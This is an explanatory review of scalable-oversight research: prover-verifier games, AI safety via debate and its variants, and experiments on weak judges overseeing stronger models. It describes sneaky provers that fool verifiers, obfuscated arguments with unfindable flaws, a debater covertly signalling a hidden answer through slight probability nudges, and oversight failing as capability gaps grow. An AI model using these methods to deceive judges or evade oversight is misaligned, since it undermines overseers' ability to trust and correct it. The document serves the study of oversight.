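Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and the sneaky solutions went from obvious mistakes to subtle ones, such as translating one phrase of the problem into the wrong equation. Human raters also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although no humans took part in the training. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. This suggests that what helps a small model check a solution can also help a person.

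Sneaky solutions that fooled the verifier also became harder for people to recognise, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. The solutions were to school maths problems, which raters could have worked through themselves with more time, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help people check an argument they couldn't follow even with unlimited time.

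The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computation, but became unstable with a verifier ten times smaller than that range. When the verifier was the same size as the prover, it stopped becoming more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, an AI system that is very good at predicting people might fool them more easily than it fools a small model, and training against the small model wouldn't fix that.

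The helpful prover gained only about half as much accuracy in training as the model trained for correct answers alone, a shortfall the researchers call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tries to avoid this by dividing the work between two models. The solver trains only to get the right answer, and the translator rewrites the solver's work in a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer.

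In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right 56.9% of the time after translation and 57.0% before it. A single model trained in roughly the original way was right 22.3% of the time, though this may partly be because it couldn't reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee used small, older models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

The translator's argument may have little to do with how the solver found the answer. That doesn't matter to someone who wants to check the answer, as long as the argument is valid. But the argument would then be poor evidence about the solver, including whether it had a hidden reason for its choice.

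Both experiments relied on known answers to decide which solutions were correct. Without them, developers couldn't tell which solutions to reward in either role. *Neural Interactive Proofs* also identifies theoretical limitations in the version of the game that Kirchner and colleagues built on. In that game, the verifier scores each solution separately, so no opponent reads a sneaky solution and points out the mistake.

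## Two AIs arguing before a human judge

*Debate* adds a second AI system that earns a reward for pointing out the first one's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.

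Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a strong program's move is good, but if a second copy of the program replies and the two copies play to the end, she only has to count the score. In a debate, the judge likewise sees only one of an enormous number of possible lines of argument. That line is good evidence only if each debater would have exposed any weakness in the other's case. The proposal therefore rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

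Developers would train the debaters by having copies of a model argue against each other many times. If the training worked, people could use the model's opening answer without holding a debate.

### Tracing a false total to one number

Suppose Alice, one of the debaters, says there are seven prime numbers from 0 to 15. There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left, so the judge doesn't have to count the primes.

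| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Her totals for the halves | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 for 0–7, 3 for 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 for 8–11, 2 for 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 for 12–13, 1 for 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of totals adds up and then tests whether 15 is prime. It equals 3 × 5, so Bob wins. Bob would always have had a false half to choose, wherever Alice put the false entry, because two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total. If she had said six and given correct totals throughout, he would have had no false half to choose.

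Doubling the range adds only one round. For numbers below a trillion, the judge would need to do about 40 additions and test one number.

### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a *polynomial-time* algorithm, the kind that can solve the problems in P. They proved that with such a judge and perfect play by both debaters, debate can settle every problem in *PSPACE*. This class contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, however long the computer takes.

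PSPACE includes all of NP, because a computer can try every certificate in turn and reuse the same memory. It also includes questions about exact counts of primes. A computer can go through the numbers one by one and store only the current number and the running total, although each extra binary digit doubles how many numbers it must check.

The proof treats a debate as a series of choices. If only Alice speaks, she wins when some statement of hers passes the judge's check, so her statement acts as a certificate. If Bob can reply, she needs a statement that passes whatever he says. Any problem in PSPACE can take the form of a longer question of this kind,

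$$\exists x_1\,\forall x_2\,\exists x_3\cdots\; H(q,x_1,x_2,x_3,\ldots)=1,$$

where $q$ is the original question, $H$ is the judge's check, and Alice and Bob take turns choosing the statements $x_1, x_2, x_3$ and so on. The symbols $\exists$ and $\forall$ mean "there is" and "for every". The formula is true exactly when Alice can win against every possible reply, so the winner of a perfectly played debate gives the right answer.

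Perfect play is a very strong assumption. Bob has to know which half of the range contains the false total, and the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power to work out such things. It also assumes that training has found the best strategies and that the judge applies an exact rule without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and say experiments are needed to show whether debate works with people.

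"AI safety via debate" gives an everyday example in which Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped the debate before Bob's last statement would have picked Alaska. The debate is therefore supposed to continue until one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

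The debaters must also be unable to fake the evidence they reveal. If a coin lands where the judge can't see it and nobody can show it to her, arguing about whether it landed heads is useless.

### When nobody can find the false step

In 2020 Beth Barnes described a problem from her experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can make an obfuscated argument, which has a faulty step that an honest opponent can't find.

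Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A quick test shows Bob that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't tell him the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he would have to factor the number to say which. It takes about 3,300 such splits to reach a single candidate, and if Bob guesses at each one, his chance of ending at a factor is roughly 1 in $10^{1000}$. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either, so she can produce this argument with little computation.

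In this case the judge could run the quick test herself, but many questions have no such test. On those questions, Bob may say that there must be a mistake somewhere but be unable to find it. If the judge sides with Alice, obfuscated arguments will win, but if she sides with Bob, he can defeat any long argument, including a correct one, by making the same complaint.

### Writing out the whole argument

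*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to produce a full argument in steps that people could check, instead of using repeated splitting. Bob looks for a faulty step, and the judge consults people only about the step Bob disputes. Alice can't use her trick with the ranges because she would have to write out far more steps than any computer could.

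The honest debater can win this game with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is, so a person might read only a few sentences of a long contract. But the method works only when someone can write out the complete argument. For a large program, that could mean documenting how and why every part of the code works.

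The simplest version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. Another version allows their answers to vary at random. Each answer must then be an independent draw with a fixed probability, and small changes in these probabilities must have a limited effect on the conclusion, measured by a constant $K$.

A constant number of judgements can still be very large. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the version with random answers, and its formula requires about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step when $K$ is 1. That number comes from a proof, and nobody has tuned it for practical use.

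Competition between the debaters matters because the strongest classical theorems about interactive proofs with a single prover fail when the computation requires human judgement. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-AI protocols for some such computations.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting but gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the *prover*, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. She earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of his errors, and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates as the standard.

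Suppose Alice makes a false claim and splits it into ten smaller claims. Exactly one of these is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and Alice gains very little, even though Bob hasn't found the false claim.

Unfortunately, he can do the same to an honest argument. Suppose all ten smaller claims are true and the main claim needs every one of them. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This denies the main claim completely, even though it gives each smaller claim a 90% chance of being true, which is only 10 percentage points too low. To win, Alice needs an argument whose conclusion is less sensitive to small errors in these estimates.

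The researchers call an argument *ρ-stable* if the chance that its conclusion changes is at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each smaller claim has at most an $\varepsilon$ chance of having its correct answer reversed. When a conclusion needs all ten of its claims to be true, $\rho$ is 10. For a majority vote with two thirds of the votes in favour, $\rho$ is 4, whether there are dozens of votes or thousands.

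If Alice can answer all of her own smaller claims and her argument is stable enough, honesty guarantees her a minimum expected reward. If she is dishonest, Bob can keep her average reward close to zero without using vastly more computation than she does, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs toward rejecting true claims rather than rewarding false ones, but it protects against false claims only on average over many questions. The upper bound on Bob's extra computation also grows very quickly with the number of claims per round. One factor in it is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

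The original paper's main theorem had an error that came from the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed it, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors.

Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about obfuscated arguments. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the original version, she wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she had given. She had asked how to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, not just how to avoid false arguments, which a judge can already do by ignoring everything that might be obfuscated. An ordinary proof, which needs every step, is too unstable for the protocol.

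Brown-Cohen and Irving show that stable arguments exist when enough independent pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but they don't know whether most questions meet that condition. They also assume that the two debaters have similar abilities. The guarantee fails if one debater knows where the flaw is and the other has no way to find it.

### Choosing what to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of her smaller claims at random for the next round.

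Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support a statistical method, and lists 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of those on her list don't. Bob then has at least a 26% chance of finding a false claim by checking one listed paper at random. If she had listed only 50 papers, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and his chance of finding it might be only 2%. Bob could then object that the argument was too sensitive to a single error.

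The measure of sensitivity that the researchers use is equivalent to $\rho$ in the earlier protocol. Bob has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of following a false claim to another false one in each round, so over $d$ rounds his chance of catching Alice is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{\rho}\right)^d.$$

With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, his chance of catching her in one debate is 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times would raise his chance of catching her at least once to 95%. Those debates would take at most 191 human judgements, whereas checking every claim at the bottom would take 970,299 if each claim splits into 99 smaller ones.

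The new protocol protects against false answers on each question, not just on average. Each debater also has an honest strategy that works whatever the other does, which should make training easier. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy depended on Alice's.

The protocol still doesn't help with the ranges of possible factors. Alice's claim requires both halves of each range to contain no factor, so $\rho$ is only 2, but with about 3,300 rounds Bob would need something like $10^{1000}$ repetitions. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in general if it learns about human judgement only by asking people questions and has no usable relationship between their answers at the bottom of the debate. A better protocol would therefore need to know more about how people's answers depend on one another.

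### What the theorems take from people

All of these protocols take people's final answers as the standard of truth. A shared bias harms this assumption more than random disagreement between people does. A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what would happen if people always thought claims with a negative tone were improbable. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to evaluate a huge tree of human judgements. Speed doesn't help if people's biases would lead them to the wrong conclusion even after going through the whole tree. He was particularly concerned about plans to use such methods on AI safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

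Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who have to learn from a judge who sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose the best learner would make at most $d$ mistakes with a perfect judge. If the judge instead gives $k$ wrong verdicts, there are problems on which every learner makes a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, $k$ wrong labels lead to much closer to $k$ extra mistakes, because the learner's error rate eventually approaches that of the labels.

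### Knowing more or computing more

Lechner and colleagues also question why the theory of debate focuses on computation. They doubt that any AI system will be able to solve the hardest cases of NP problems, let alone PSPACE problems. When a system appears to solve such cases, as with AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that arise in practice. If so, an AI's advantage over people would lie mainly in what it has learned about the world.

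If so, the fact that a perfect debater could defend the truth matters less than whether training would produce one. The debaters don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept, and they never see the correct answers, so they have to learn from the judge's verdicts.

Lechner and colleagues give a simple case in which this goes wrong. The same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly, and Alice can support her answer with either of two arguments. The good argument always leads the judge to the truth, while the bad one leads the judge to accept whatever answer Bob supports. If Alice chooses her first answer and argument at random, a quarter of the time she starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument. If Bob then agrees with her each time, she wins, so she never has a reason to change and keeps giving the wrong answer.

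Bob's goal is usually to minimise his losses in the worst case. In that case Alice always has an argument he can't refute, so agreeing with her looks as good as any other strategy, even though it seems silly. If developers instead measure his losses against what he could have achieved, he should oppose her every time, and Alice will make at most 1.5 mistakes on average. In another constructed case, even debaters with this better goal can be wrong on half of the questions, while debaters who cooperate are wrong at most once.

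I find the general objection convincing, though artificial cases can't show how often real training would fail in these ways. The objection also makes debate look less suited to the conclusions Christiano worried about most. A system that has learned to recognise unmaintainable code from millions of examples may have no argument to split into steps. Barnes similarly says that models may have learned things for which they have no argument people could understand.

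### Winning honestly and steering the judge

An opponent can fix some of the problems with one-sided arguments. If Alice leaves out the unfavourable trials of a drug, Bob can win by mentioning them. But he has no reason to correct a false impression that doesn't affect who wins.

Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. Even if every statement were true and the verdict correct, the judge could still form an opinion about the cause, which nobody had debated.

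Their theorems cover a narrower problem. In the version of doubly-efficient debate with random human answers, Alice reports a probability at each step. Because the protocol tolerates small errors, she can shift all of her reports slightly up or down to signal a hidden yes or no, with almost no effect on her chance of winning. The more steps there are, the more a reader can learn about the hidden answer from the record. This shows that a debate can reach a correct verdict and still communicate something else, but it doesn't show that a judge would come to believe something false.

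The leak in this model is also slow. With $K = 1$, the theorem about safe nudges covers nudges smaller than 1 in 2,400, and by the researchers' formula it would take millions of steps to reveal most of one yes-or-no answer. A debater writing ordinary prose has far more freedom than this model allows.

Holland and colleagues suggest letting Bob challenge the average error over a series of steps, which would expose a consistent nudge too small to notice in any one step. The judge would have to check more, and this only works against that kind of signal.

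### Judges who can't see the text

Most of the early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In one by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a simple AI that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels that two competing agents chose to reveal. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

In the first experiments with people reading long texts, in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people write arguments for the correct and incorrect answers to questions about a text. Human judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them, and a second round of counterarguments didn't help either.

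Later experiments went better. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue about a text while human judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argued for one answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. With debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without it.

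These gains may overstate how much debate helps people check an argument. The judges in the later experiments couldn't read a text that the debaters could quote, so some of the improvement probably came from learning what the text said. An overseer who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning has a different problem. Debate's advantage over consultancy also depended partly on the rules, since the adviser in the 2023 experiment had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

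### Judges who can't follow the reasoning

Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested that position in 2024, using weaker language models to judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than in the experiments with hidden texts. When the judge could see all the relevant information, debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer alone.

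Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated when debate helps. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. In the debate condition, a second copy of the model acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which saw both the problem and the solution, then judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

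The researchers scored judges by how well they recognised both correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge couldn't score well by approving everything. The score runs from 0 to 100, and the table shows how many points the critic added compared with consultancy.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
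| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance, and the gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many correct ones as before.

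In those pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge usually did some checking of its own. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and its presence seemed to make the judge check less. For example, among the correct verdicts reviewed, the gpt-oss judge had checked the solution in 82% under consultancy but only 31% under debate. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

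Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The benefit therefore came from a single critique, much like those that help people find bugs in code. On the programming tasks, a second proposer arguing for its own solution didn't provide the same benefit.

When debate worked, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's. That is good news if the critic is honest. But nobody had trained these critics to win debates, and training might produce critics better at persuading the judge than at finding mistakes. The experiment also can't show how people would respond to the critics, because every judge was a language model.

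These experiments also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Irving thinks most experiments since Barnes's have been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer to see trained human judges study each debate closely and reach the right answer with very high reliability, instead of beating a comparison group by a statistically significant margin.

### As the gap in ability grows

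A strong critic can help a weak judge, but a strong opponent is harder to oversee. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how quickly oversight fails as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They had language models play four games in which one side acts as the overseer, and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess. They also estimated how well oversight would work in a chain where each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one.

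A chain of overseers using debate had an estimated success rate of 51.7% when the final system was 400 Elo points above the first overseer. In chess, the stronger player would be expected to score about 91% at that gap. The estimated success rates were 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a game in which an overseer judges an adviser's war plans. All four rates were lower for even stronger systems.
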